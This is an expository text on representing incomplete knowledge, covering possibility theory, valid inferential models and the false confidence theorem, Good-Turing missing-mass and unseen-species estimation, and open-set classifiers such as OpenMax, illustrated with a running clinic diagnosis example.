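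When a system needs the masses themselves, it can approximate them. The summarization algorithm keeps the focal sets with the largest masses and merges the rest into their union. Applied to the combined evidence at the clinic, it might keep flu at 0.375 and a cold at 0.25, and merge {flu, cold} into the frame, which then has mass 0.375. The plausibility of pneumonia rises from 0.15 to 0.375, while the plausibilities of flu and a cold don't change. The approximation makes the system more cautious than the evidence requires, which is usually better than making it less cautious.

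Another option is simulation, in which a program draws one meaning at random for each source, takes their intersection, discards the draw if the intersection is empty, and counts the results. This works well when conflict is low, but on Zadeh's two doctors it would discard 9,999 out of 10,000 draws.

The designer can also decide in advance which sets matter. Gordon and Shortliffe note that their four causes of jaundice have 15 non-empty subsets, but doctors care about only seven: the four individual diseases, the pair that starts inside the liver, the pair that starts outside it, and the whole list. These seven sets form a tree that replaces the full collection, though combining evidence can still produce intersections outside the tree.

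A stricter limit is to allow only nested focal sets, each containing the one before it. The nurse's note has this form, since {flu} lies inside {flu, cold}, which lies inside the frame. When the sets are nested, the plausibilities of the single answers, here 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, are enough to recover every mass, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would need to store only 1,000 numbers. Dempster's rule does not preserve the nesting. Once the pharmacist's call had put mass on a cold alone, the focal sets included both {flu} and {cold}, neither of which contains the other.

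## How does possibility theory represent incomplete knowledge?

Possibility theory works directly with numbers like the plausibilities from the nurse's note, which were 1 for flu, 0.5 for a cold and 0.2 for pneumonia. A possibility distribution, written π, gives each answer on the frame a degree between 0 and 1. A degree of 0 means current knowledge rules the answer out. A degree of 1 means nothing known counts against it, which is much weaker than saying it is true. At least one answer must have degree 1, and several may.

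Two measures extend these degrees to a set of answers A:

Π(A), the possibility of A = the largest π(x) among the answers x in A

N(A), the necessity of A = 1 − Π(not A)

"Flu or cold" has a possibility of 1, the larger of flu's 1 and cold's 0.5. Its necessity is 0.8, which is 1 minus pneumonia's possibility of 0.2. A cold alone has a possibility of 0.5 and a necessity of 0, because flu is fully possible.

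Probability is additive, whereas possibility is "maxitive", meaning that the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B. Suppose a doctor gives flu a possibility of 1 and pneumonia 0.2. If the doctor then splits pneumonia into bacterial and viral and gives each 0.2, pneumonia as a whole still has a possibility of 0.2 and flu still has 1.

The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of their two possibilities, but the possibility of "A and B" is not always the smaller. Dubois and Prade correct Peter Cheeseman, a defender of probability in AI, on this point. If a doctor knows nothing about whether a patient has flu, "flu" and "no flu" each have a possibility of 1, but they can't both be true, so the possibility of the two together is 0. The necessity of "A and B", however, is the smaller of their two necessities.

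Under total ignorance, every answer has possibility 1. Every set that leaves out at least one answer then has necessity 0, since an answer outside it is fully possible. Under complete knowledge, one answer has possibility 1 and the rest have 0. A plain list of candidate diseases falls in between, with 1 for each disease on the list and 0 for the rest. Dubois presents possibility theory as a graded version of such lists, with a rule of caution that gives every answer the highest degree the evidence allows.

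### The link with nested focal sets

To turn possibilities into masses, sort the answers from most to least possible and take the drop from each level to the next. The drop from 1 to 0.5 puts a mass of 0.5 on {flu}. The drop from 0.5 to 0.2 puts 0.3 on {flu, cold}, and the last drop, from 0.2 to 0, puts 0.2 on the whole frame. These are the masses of the nurse's note. If the levels are π₁ = 1 > π₂ > … > πₙ, with πₙ₊₁ = 0, the general formula is

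m(Aᵢ) = πᵢ − πᵢ₊₁

where Aᵢ is the set of answers with a possibility of at least πᵢ.

*New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001) restates the general result from Shafer's 1976 book that a plausibility function is a possibility measure exactly when its focal sets are nested, and that belief is then the same as necessity. Nesting produces the maximum rule because, for any set A, an answer in both A and the smallest focal set that overlaps A also lies in every larger focal set. That single answer therefore has the same plausibility as the whole of A.

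Nested focal sets cannot represent evidence on both sides of a question. Either A or its opposite always has possibility 1, so at least one has necessity 0. Dubois gives the example of John, who reports that a president is between 60 and 70 years old. If there is a probability p that John knows nothing and made this up, ages from 60 to 70 get possibility 1 and all other ages get p. If John may also be lying, some mass moves to the ages outside the range. Two of the focal sets then have no age in common, so the sets are not nested and no possibility distribution can represent them.

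After the pharmacist's call, Dempster's rule assigned a belief of 0.375 to flu and 0.25 to a cold, but a possibility distribution would have to give at least one of them a necessity of 0.

### Combining and updating possibilities

The standard cautious way to combine two sources is to take the smaller of the two possibilities for each answer. The pharmacist's call gives a cold a possibility of 1, and flu and pneumonia 0.6 each. Combining these with the note's values gives 0.6 for flu, 0.5 for a cold and 0.2 for pneumonia. The highest possibility is now 0.6, and Dubois and colleagues treat its shortfall from 1, here 0.4, as the amount of conflict. The conflict was 0.20 under Dempster's rule, which assumes independent sources.

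The minimum rule does not require distinct sources. Ten copies of the nurse's note leave the possibility of a cold at 0.5, whereas multiplying ten plausibilities would lower it to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Dubois and colleagues prove that the minimum is the least specific result that is at least as specific as both sources. The disadvantage is that ten nurses who had examined the patient independently and written the same note would also count for no more than one.

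Possibility theorists agree on the maximum rule but, as Dubois notes, they disagree about conditioning, which means revising the distribution after learning a fact for certain. If a reliable test rules out flu, a cold is left at 0.5 and pneumonia at 0.2, and one of them has to rise to 1. Quantitative, or product-based, conditioning divides both values by the larger, so a cold gets 1 and pneumonia gets 0.4. These match the plausibilities that Dempster's rule gave for the same test. Qualitative, or min-based, conditioning raises only the cold to 1 and leaves pneumonia at 0.2.

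Which rule is better depends on what the numbers mean. If the doctor meant only that a cold is more possible than pneumonia, the ratio of 0.5 to 0.2 is meaningless, and she should use the min-based rule, which needs only the order. Both rules meet Cox's requirement for reasonable belief that the degree of "A and B" depend only on the degree of A and the degree of B given A. Cox tried to prove that probability is the only acceptable measure, but Dubois and Prade reply that he excluded the minimum with a technical assumption about second derivatives that has no basis in common sense.

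Most evidence changes the odds without ruling anything out. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Bayes' rule for such cases and applies it to training neural networks. The rule multiplies each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence, then divides by the largest product instead of the sum. Suppose flu, a cold and pneumonia have possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and a test is positive in 10% of flu cases, 80% of colds and 40% of pneumonias. After a positive result, the products are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.08. Dividing by 0.4 gives flu 0.25, a cold 1 and pneumonia 0.2. The divisor measures how well the evidence agrees with the earlier possibilities, so a very small divisor suggests that they conflict.

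### Where do the numbers come from?

Possibilities can come from relative likelihoods, which are each answer's likelihood divided by the largest, as in Shafer's 1976 measure of plausibility. The whooping-cough patient's likelihoods of 2%, 1% and 1% give possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The other patient's likelihoods of 80%, 40% and 40% give the same possibilities, so dividing by the maximum, like dividing by the sum, hides a badly fitting frame.

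Another source is a probability distribution. Suppose it gives flu 0.6, a cold 0.3 and pneumonia 0.1. Dubois and colleagues describe two conversions, one for measured frequencies and one for a person's betting odds:

| | Probability | Possibility, from frequencies | Possibility, from betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

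Converting good frequency data into possibilities should lose as little information as possible. Each answer's possibility is the total probability of all answers that are no more probable than it, including itself. If a cold has probability 0.3 and the less probable answers total 0.1, the cold's possibility is 0.4. This gives the most specific distribution in which every set of answers has a possibility at least as high as its probability.

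Betting odds need more cautious interpretation, because someone who offers even odds may know that the outcomes are equally likely or may know nothing about them. Smets assumed that a person who has to bet divides each focal set's mass equally among its members, which gives the pignistic probability. Many mass functions lead to the same odds. Dubois and colleagues prove that the one that is least informative, by two measures of information, has nested focal sets, so it corresponds to a possibility distribution. A disease's possibility is found by comparing its probability with that of every disease, itself included, and adding the smaller number from each comparison. If a cold has probability 0.3 and the other two diseases have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, the cold's possibility is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7.

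Both conversions hide the exact frequencies. A reader who sees possibilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 can conclude that flu has a probability of at least 0.6, but she can recover the original frequencies only if she knows which conversion was used. The loss is worst for an even split, since both conversions turn (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) into (1, 1, 1), the distribution for total ignorance. Possibility theory alone therefore cannot distinguish the clinic with 30,000 records from the clinic with none, although belief functions can.

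Possibilities can also come from nested confidence sets. An expert might be 80% sure that an illness lasts 4 to 7 days and 95% sure that it lasts 2 to 10. Durations from 4 to 7 days then have possibility 1, other durations between 2 and 10 days have 0.2, and anything outside that range has 0.05. Dubois obtains a similar distribution from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far from its mean. Values two and three standard deviations from the mean get possibilities of 1/4 and 1/9. A p-value curve, which plots the p-value of every candidate value for an unknown quantity, contains a confidence set for each confidence level and gives a possibility distribution in the same way.

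### Possibilities with a guaranteed error rate

Ryan Martin, a statistician at North Carolina State University, has built a theory of inference on such curves. An inferential model turns data into a lower and an upper degree of support for every hypothesis about an unknown quantity θ (Martin, 2025, *Possibilistic inferential models*). Martin and Chuanhai Liu first used random sets to do this. They proved that only nested random sets were worth using, which led to possibility theory.

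The current version has two steps. The first ranks the candidate values of θ by their relative likelihood R(z, θ), where z is the observed data. The second calibrates the ranking:

π(θ) = the probability, if θ is the true value, of getting data Z with R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ)

The possibility of θ is the chance of seeing data that fit θ no better than the actual data do. Seidenfeld's two tosses of a bent coin, one head and one tail, gave the 0.9 hypothesis a relative likelihood of 0.09/0.21, or about 0.43. If that hypothesis is true, one head has a probability of 0.18, and the only result that fits worse, no heads, has a probability of 0.01. The 0.9 hypothesis therefore has a possibility of 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19, and the 0.3 hypothesis has a possibility of 1.

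The calibration gives the model what *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) calls strong validity. For every level α, the true value of θ gets a possibility of α or less with probability at most α. The values with a possibility of at least 0.05 therefore form a 95% confidence set. Under validity, a weaker condition that applies to each hypothesis separately, a false hypothesis gets a necessity above 0.95 with probability at most 0.05.

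Raw relative likelihoods have no such guarantee. *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021) argues that they need one, because without a prior they have no Bayesian justification either. Under Martin's large-sample approximation, a relative likelihood of 0.05 corresponds to a calibrated possibility of 0.014 when there is one unknown parameter, 0.05 when there are two and 0.82 when there are ten. With ten parameters, an analyst who used the raw numbers would give the true values a possibility of 0.05 or less in 82% of samples.

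A model that gives every hypothesis possibility 1 and necessity 0 is valid but useless. Martin therefore also wants the curves to be narrow, and reports a proof that in large samples they become as narrow as standard theory allows. Computing the curves directly is hard because it requires simulating many data sets for every candidate value of θ, but he has developed faster approximations.

### The false confidence theorem

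Martin's main argument against using probability to represent incomplete knowledge began with work on satellite collisions. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how operators estimate the risk when two objects pass close to each other in orbit. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects and S the standard deviation of the error in their estimated separation. They collide if their true separation is less than R.

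Suppose the best estimate is a direct hit. If the errors are normal and equally large in both directions, the probability of collision is 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), where R is the satellites' combined radius and S is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. When S is ten times R, this is about 0.5%. No other estimate gives a higher probability, so the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident of safety, even when the satellites are about to collide. Worse tracking data increase S and make her even more confident, which engineers call probability dilution. Errors this large are common, since satellites are metres across and the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

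Operators can respond by acting on very small probabilities. A NASA group treated any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would flag 91.2% of impending head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, 64.8% when it is 20 times R, and none when it is more than 33.74 times R.

Their theorem extends the problem to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability density over a continuous unknown. For any true value and any two levels below 100%, say 99% and 95%, there is a false proposition to which the method gives at least 99% probability in at least 95% of data sets. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the method almost always gives it less than 1% probability. The proposition that the value lies outside this region is false, but it gets all the remaining probability.

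Possibility doesn't shrink with the size of a region, because it is a maximum and not a sum. If the estimated separation is 5R and S is again 10R, the probability of collision is about 0.4%. The possibility of collision depends on the collision separation closest to the estimate. That separation is 4R from the estimate, so the possibility is exp(−0.4²/2), or about 0.92, and the necessity of safety is only about 0.08. As the tracking data get worse, the possibility of collision rises towards 1.

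Giving up additivity is not enough to prevent false confidence. Balch and colleagues point out that a belief function that is only slightly non-additive can be almost as misleading as a probability. For satellites, they recommend drawing a confidence region around each position and moving a satellite whenever the regions overlap. With regions of four standard deviations, this would limit collisions to 0.227% of close approaches. Poor data make the regions overlap more often, so operators would need extra manoeuvres or better tracking to maintain this guarantee.

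### Objections from Bayesians

Martin simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 25 points scattered around a line that crosses zero at −3. A Bayesian analysis with a standard default prior often gave high probability to the false claim that the line crosses zero above −1. Martin uses this result to answer the objection that false confidence affects only trivial hypotheses, such as the claim that θ is not exactly some particular number.

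The simulation and the satellite example show that the problem can affect questions people care about, but not how common it is. The proof relies on a region around the true value, which an analyst doesn't know. Balch and colleagues accept that someone has to check in each application whether the affected propositions matter. Martin conjectures that the problem affects non-linear functions of the parameters, such as the ratio that determines where a line crosses zero.

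A Bayesian can also question whether validity is the right standard. Suppose operators know how often satellites pass at each distance and use those frequencies as their prior. Then about 0.4% of the approaches they give a 0.4% chance of collision will end in one. The operators will have been confident of safety before each of those collisions, but the risk they stated will have been correct on average. Validity is stricter because it limits errors for every possible true value, however rare.

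Martin accepts probability where there is genuine prior information, but argues against default priors, which do not describe how often anything happens. This division seems reasonable, but he also thinks that people rarely know nothing at all about a quantity. Many real problems will fall between these two cases, with only partial prior information, and he is still developing methods for them.

An older objection is that anyone whose degrees of belief are not additive can be made to lose money. If your prices for bets on flu and on no flu add up to less than 1, someone can buy both from you and profit whatever happens. Martin replies that this assumes you buy and sell at the same price. He treats necessity as the highest price you would pay for a bet and possibility as the lowest price you would sell it for. In the clinic example, the doctor would pay up to 0.5 for a bet that returns 1 if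 the patient has flu, and would not sell it for less than 1. With the data fixed, nobody can force a certain loss on someone who bets this way. Martin leaves to other papers the case where someone bets both before and after the data arrive.

Balch and colleagues concede that a valid method, meaning one with good error rates, can still produce poor inferences. For example, a rule that doesn't use the data at all, but returns the full set of possible values 95% of the time and one arbitrary value otherwise, counts as a 95% confidence procedure.

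### Conformal prediction as a possibility distribution

Conformal prediction, a machine learning method that turns a model's scores into sets of predictions, fits the same scheme. Suppose a clinic knows how long 19 earlier patients were ill and wants to predict how long the next one will be ill. It adds a candidate duration to the list and scores how well each of the 20 values fits the other 19. The candidate's conformal p-value is the share of the 20 values, including the candidate, that fit no better than the candidate does.

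If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the true duration is equally likely to take any place in this ranking, so its p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less. If the clinic keeps every candidate duration with a p-value above 0.05, the resulting set will therefore contain the true duration at least 95% of the time. This rate is an average over patients, and the set may contain the true duration less often for a particular type of patient.

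Martin, building on work with Leonardo Cella, treats each p-value as the candidate's possibility. He derives the formula by ranking the candidates and then calibrating the ranking, as for any inferential model. The clinic does not know the true distribution of durations, but the calculation does not depend on it once he treats the 20 values as given and only their order as random. Users of conformal prediction usually keep one set at one level, but with the whole possibility distribution the clinic could also find the possibility that the illness lasts more than 5 days, which is the largest p-value among durations over 5 days.

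The p-values form a proper possibility distribution only if at least one candidate has a p-value of 1, which may not happen when the candidates are a short list of diseases. The whooping-cough patient might get p-values below 0.05 for flu, a cold and pneumonia, so the prediction set would be empty. Rescaling the p-values would make one of the three diseases look fully possible. If the clinic doesn't rescale them, it can treat the low maximum as a sign that the right disease may be missing from the frame.

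## How can data reveal how much has not been seen?

Belief functions and possibility theory let a clinic admit that the right disease may be missing from its list, but neither estimates how often that happens. A clinic can estimate this from its records. Suppose it has a random sample of 100 records containing 30 different diagnoses. Twelve appear in one record each, four in two records each, and the other 14 share the remaining 80 records. The missing mass is the chance that the next patient's diagnosis appears in none of these records.

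If the clinic uses each disease's share of the records as its probability, the probabilities of the 30 observed diagnoses add up to 1, leaving none for a new diagnosis. Good's 1953 paper gives a better estimate of the probability of a new diagnosis, now called the Good-Turing estimate. It is the share of records whose diagnosis occurs exactly once, here 12/100, or 0.12.

### Holding back one record at a time

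A leave-one-out argument explains why counting these single occurrences, or singletons, works. The clinic holds back one record, treats it as the next patient's, and checks whether its diagnosis appears among the other 99. The diagnosis will be new only if it appears once in the full set of 100. If the clinic does this with every record in turn, 12 of the 100 trials will produce a new diagnosis.

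*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) writes the argument as an equation, in which the expected missing mass after n records equals the probability that record n + 1 matches none of the first n. The records are independent draws from one population, so any of them can serve as record n + 1. Each trial compares a record with only n − 1 others, so the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample of n − 1 and slightly too high for a sample of n. The average excess is at most 1/n, or 0.01 for this clinic.

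The same check corrects the probabilities of rare diseases that did appear, because a disease that appears once in 100 records is probably rarer than one in 100. A held-back record matches exactly one other when its diagnosis occurs twice in the full set. Four diagnoses occur twice, so they account for eight records. The 12 diagnoses seen only once therefore get a combined probability of about 0.08, although they make up 0.12 of the records.

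### How far off can the estimate be?

Let M be the missing mass, GT the Good-Turing estimate and N the number of records. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives this guarantee from inequalities that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz published in 2003, and uses singletons to bound how often a language model makes errors. The 1/N term allows for the small bias, and the square root term allows for chance variation in both M and GT. At 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is about 4.38.

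| Records | Largest error allowed at 95% confidence | Typical error for the least favourable population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

With 100 records, the guarantee places the missing mass between 0 and 0.64, which is almost no help. The last column comes from *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017), which shows that in large samples Good-Turing's average squared error is at most about 0.618/N whatever the population. The paper also proves that no other estimator can bring the worst case below 0.25/N. At 100 records that lower limit is a typical error of 0.05, so there is limited room to improve on Good-Turing.

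The two columns differ partly because a 95% guarantee has to cover unlucky samples, and partly because the guarantee is loose. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) reports Herbert Robbins's result that the average squared error is at most 1/N for N records. By Chebyshev's inequality, this gives a 95% margin of 0.45 for 100 records, somewhat smaller than 0.52.

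A clinic can also estimate the error from its own counts. If Φ₁ diagnoses occur once and Φ₂ occur twice, Rajaraman and colleagues' large-sample formula for the average squared error is

[2Φ₂/N + (Φ₁/N)(1 − Φ₁/N)] / N

For this clinic it gives (0.08 + 0.12 × 0.88)/100, or about 0.0019, whose square root is 0.043. The estimated missing mass is therefore 0.12, give or take about 0.04.

These limits all concern absolute error. If the true missing mass is 0.0005, an estimate of 0.005 is off by less than half a percentage point but is ten times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can become accurate in relative terms for every population. Someone worried about very rare failures therefore has to assume something about how quickly the frequencies of rare types fall off.

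### How many types are missing?

Missing mass is the total probability of the unseen types, and it doesn't determine how many there are. A missing mass of 0.12 could come from 24 unseen diseases with a probability of 0.5% each or 12,000 with a probability of 0.001% each. The next patient is equally likely to have an unseen disease in both cases, but a clinic that wants to list them all has far more work to do in the second.

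Using software bugs as an example, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes the number of bugs that exist from the number that users will encounter over some period. Data give a much better estimate of the second, because any number of extremely rare bugs could exist without appearing in the sample.

The standard case is about butterflies. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping them in Malaya in the early 1940s. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Good and George Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956 with this formula:

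new types = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

Here Φᵢ is the number of types seen exactly i times, and t is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one. For another two years, t is 1, and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … over the 15 columns of Corbet's table comes to 75 new species.

The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Suppose a species turns up λ times on average in a sample of the first size. If its catches follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of missing it the first time and catching it the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the bracket as a power series gives

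e^(−λ)(tλ − t²λ²/2! + t³λ³/3! − …)

The chance of catching the species exactly i times in the first sample is e^(−λ)λⁱ/i!, which is the factor that multiplies tⁱ. Summing over all species turns these factors into the expected values of Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₃ and so on. Corbet had observed the actual counts, so he could forecast new species without knowing the frequency of any of them.

### Why long forecasts fail

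The powers of t make the formula unreliable as soon as the new sample is larger than the old one. For four more years of trapping, t is 2, and the 15th column of Corbet's table is multiplied by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The formula then predicts 8,388 new species from a table that contains 435. Leaving out the 15th column, which covers six species, changes the prediction to −188,220.

Chatterjee and colleagues explain the failure by again holding back a record. Removing one record barely changes the Good-Turing estimate, but it can change the Good-Toulmin estimate enormously when t is large.

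In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different and 14,376 appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next word of a newly found play would have a 1.6% chance of being one not found in his known works. For a whole new body of work of the same length, the Good-Toulmin formula predicts about 11,430 such words. Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, more than he did use, even though their combined probability was so small. They could give only a minimum because nobody can count all the words too rare to appear in his works, just as nobody can count all the rare bugs in a program.

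They also stabilized the formula for moderate values of t by shrinking its later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that this method amounts to stopping the series at a random point and averaging over the possible stopping points. The errors from stopping early tend to alternate in sign, so they partly cancel. With the setting Orlitsky and colleagues recommend, the first term in Corbet's sum keeps 94% of its value, the third 43% and the fifth 5%, and every term after the seventh vanishes. The forecast for four more years becomes 122 new species, which is plausible.

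Orlitsky and colleagues proved that such methods work for values of t up to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of the first sample, and that no method works beyond that range for every population. Doubling the largest workable t therefore requires squaring the sample size. For example, a clinic that needed 100 records to forecast up to a given t would need about 10,000 to forecast up to twice that value.

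Eriksson adds results for short, medium and long forecasts. When t is at most 1, he shows that the original formula's worst-case average squared error is within a factor of two of the best possible. He also gives prediction intervals that become accurate as samples grow, whereas practitioners had previously relied on simulations without that guarantee. For moderately larger t, he gives a new way to weight the counts that has much better worst-case guarantees than earlier methods.

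For longer forecasts, Eriksson assumes that the frequencies of rare types follow a power law. If S types have appeared so far and a is the share of them seen only once, the number of new types is about S((1 + t)ᵃ − 1). The clinic has 30 diagnoses, 12 of them singletons, so a is 0.4, and the formula predicts about 48 new diagnoses in the next 1,000 records. The data cannot confirm the power law for diseases too rare to have appeared, so the forecast is reliable only if the assumption holds for them.

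### Setting probability aside for new types

Bayesian statisticians can build an assumption about rare types into the prior. A Bayesian nonparametric prior covers distributions with no fixed number of types, whereas an ordinary prior spreads probability over a fixed list. Two common nonparametric priors are the Dirichlet process and its generalisation, the Pitman-Yor process.

Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, describe the Pitman-Yor process with an urn. The urn starts with a black ball of weight θ, and the chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight. Drawing the black ball means a new type has appeared. The statistician then returns it, increases its weight by α, and adds a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. When she draws a coloured ball, she returns it and adds another of the same colour with weight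 1.

After n draws that have produced k types, black has weight θ + kα out of a total of θ + n, so the probability of a new type is

(θ + kα) / (θ + n)

In the Dirichlet process α is 0. For the clinic's 100 records and 30 diagnoses, with θ = 5 and α = 0.3, the Pitman-Yor probability of a new diagnosis is (5 + 9)/105, or 0.133. The Dirichlet process with the same θ gives 5/105, or 0.048. More extreme records show how the methods differ:

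| 100 records contain | Good-Turing | Dirichlet, θ = 5 | Pitman-Yor, θ = 5, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one diagnosis in every record | 0 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 30 diagnoses, 12 of them once | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.133 |
| 100 different diagnoses | 1 | 0.048 | 0.333 |

The Dirichlet column doesn't change because, for a given θ, the probability of a new type depends only on the number of records. The Dirichlet process is therefore a poor choice when the variety of the data should affect the estimate. Good-Turing gives a new disease zero probability after 100 identical records, which few doctors would accept. The Pitman-Yor process avoids both problems, although its estimate of 0.05 in the first row comes almost entirely from the chosen θ.

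Statisticians usually estimate θ and α from the data. Balocchi and colleagues prove that with enough data they can recover α, which controls how common rare types are, but not θ, so they advise caution. Uncertainty about θ has little effect on predictions for the next patient, because θ carries less weight as n grows. Chatterjee and colleagues expect the choice of prior to matter much more in long forecasts, where the data alone determine less of the result.

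### Classes missing from training data

For a classifier, the types are classes. If the missing mass of its training data is 0.12, 12% of future inputs belong to classes it has never seen. A classifier that must choose from the classes it was trained on will get all those inputs wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 88%.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, tried to improve on Good-Turing for this setting. They first extended the formula to use the number of classes seen twice, three times and so on, which almost eliminated its bias but did not make the estimates meaningfully more accurate in practice. With 100 samples from 100 equally likely classes, both methods had an average squared error of 0.00235, because nearly all of the error came from chance variation.

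They then used a genetic algorithm to search for a better formula for each sample. The algorithm starts from an exact expression for the expected missing mass, randomly rewrites it in equivalent forms, and keeps the versions with the lowest estimated error. Estimating that error requires a guess at the population, which the algorithm builds partly from the Good-Turing estimate.

Lee and Böhme tested the search on six artificial populations of 100 classes, drawing 100 random samples for each setting. Averaged over the populations, its squared error was 76% of Good-Turing's with 50 observations per sample, 79% with 100 and 87% with 200. A ratio of 79% in squared error means the typical error fell by only about 11%. The search was more accurate than Good-Turing in 89% to 93% of runs and took about a minute to find a formula.

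The method did better on one real dataset, Australia's population by region. With 50 randomly chosen people, the true missing mass was 0.476. Good-Turing's 95% interval ran from 0.322 to 0.638, and the new method's ran from 0.409 to 0.565. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, where the types were the characters speaking, the squared error fell by 29% with 100 lines but by only 2% with 500. Lee and Böhme did not train any classifiers, so their results concern how well someone can audit a set of labels. For most audits, counting singletons seems good enough.

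### What the estimates need

All these methods assume that the sample comes from the population of interest. Records from a children's clinic are a poor basis for estimating the missing mass at a clinic for the elderly, and records from January may not include diseases that occur in July.

The formulas also assume that records are independent, which is often untrue of real data. Eriksson gives the example of divers counting tropical fish, who may report the same fish twice. If the clinic files two records for one patient's rare disease, that disease is no longer a singleton and the estimate falls, although nobody has learned anything new. Eriksson shows that the Good-Toulmin formula still works when observations arrive in small groups, if the groups are independent and each type counts once per group. No formula can help if the size of the groups is unlimited. In Eriksson's extreme example,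 all the unseen animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none.

The estimate also requires someone to tell the types apart. If five of the clinic's 12 singletons are misspellings of common diseases, the estimate should have been 0.07. If doctors record whooping cough as a cold, the estimate will be too low however many records they collect. The estimate also depends on how finely the clinic divides its diagnoses. If it described every patient in enough detail, each record would be unique and the missing mass would be 1. Good-Turing therefore doesn't remove the earlier problem of choosing a frame, but once someone has chosen a frame, it lets the data determine the probability of a new type.

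Even with a perfect estimate of 0.12, a doctor would not know which diseases are missing or what their symptoms are. The estimate is an average over all patients, so it is the same for someone with an ordinary cold as for the patient with whooping cough. A system has to examine a patient's symptoms to recognise that the patient doesn't fit the list. This is a separate problem, which classifiers with a reject option try to solve.

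## How can a system leave room for answers that are not on its list?

The last step in most neural network classifiers prevents them from rejecting a patient. The network computes a raw score for each disease, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. The probabilities always sum to 1 over the diseases on the frame, so the network has to divide all the probability for the patient with whooping cough among flu, cold and pneumonia.

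Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores and keeps only the differences between them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. The clinic therefore can't tell from the probabilities whether every disease scored low, which might have been a sign that none of them fits.

A system can decline to diagnose any patient whose highest probability is below some threshold. This helps with borderline cases but can fail badly for patients unlike anyone in the training data. In a linear classifier, scores grow as a patient's measurements move away from the boundaries between diseases. If the scores grow from 2, 1 and 0 to 20, 10 and 0, the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99995. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Extreme Value Machine* that classifiers of this kind mislabel unknown inputs with high confidence when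 they are far from all known data.

### Putting limits around each class

Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that builds classifiers to label known classes and reject everything else. Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the field one of its main definitions, open space risk. Open space is the part of the range of possible inputs that lies far from any training example. For a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, the definition that Rudd and colleagues quote comes down to a ratio of volumes:

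open space risk = (open space labelled as the class) / (all space labelled as the class)

Suppose a clinic's program classifies patients by how long they have been coughing. The clinic's pneumonia patients had coughed for 10 to 30 days, and the program labels every cough longer than 10 days as pneumonia. If we consider coughs of up to 110 days, the program labels a 100-day range as pneumonia, and 80 of those days lie beyond the longest recorded pneumonia case. The risk is the share of the range that lies beyond the records, here 0.8. An upper limit of 35 days would reduce the risk to 5/25, or 0.2, and the program would reject a whooping-cough patient with a 70-day cough. Scheirer's early method, the 1-vs-Set machine, similarly put a boundary on both sides of a class.

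The risk depends on the longest cough we consider. If we include coughs of up to 210 days, the original program's risk becomes 0.9. The ratio also measures volume rather than frequency, so it doesn't show how many patients will fall in the open space. A whooping-cough patient on day 20 is inside the pneumonia range with either program.

### OpenMax

Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult brought this idea to neural networks in 2016 with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax. It works in four steps:

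1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, use the fitted distribution to find the probability that its distance from the top-scoring class is abnormally large, and reduce that class's score by that proportion. Lower-ranked classes can get smaller reductions.
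4. Add up the amounts removed to make a score for "unknown", and apply softmax to the longer list.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. Averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. Similarly, if the largest of many independent quantities tends towards a distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families, including the reversed Weibull.

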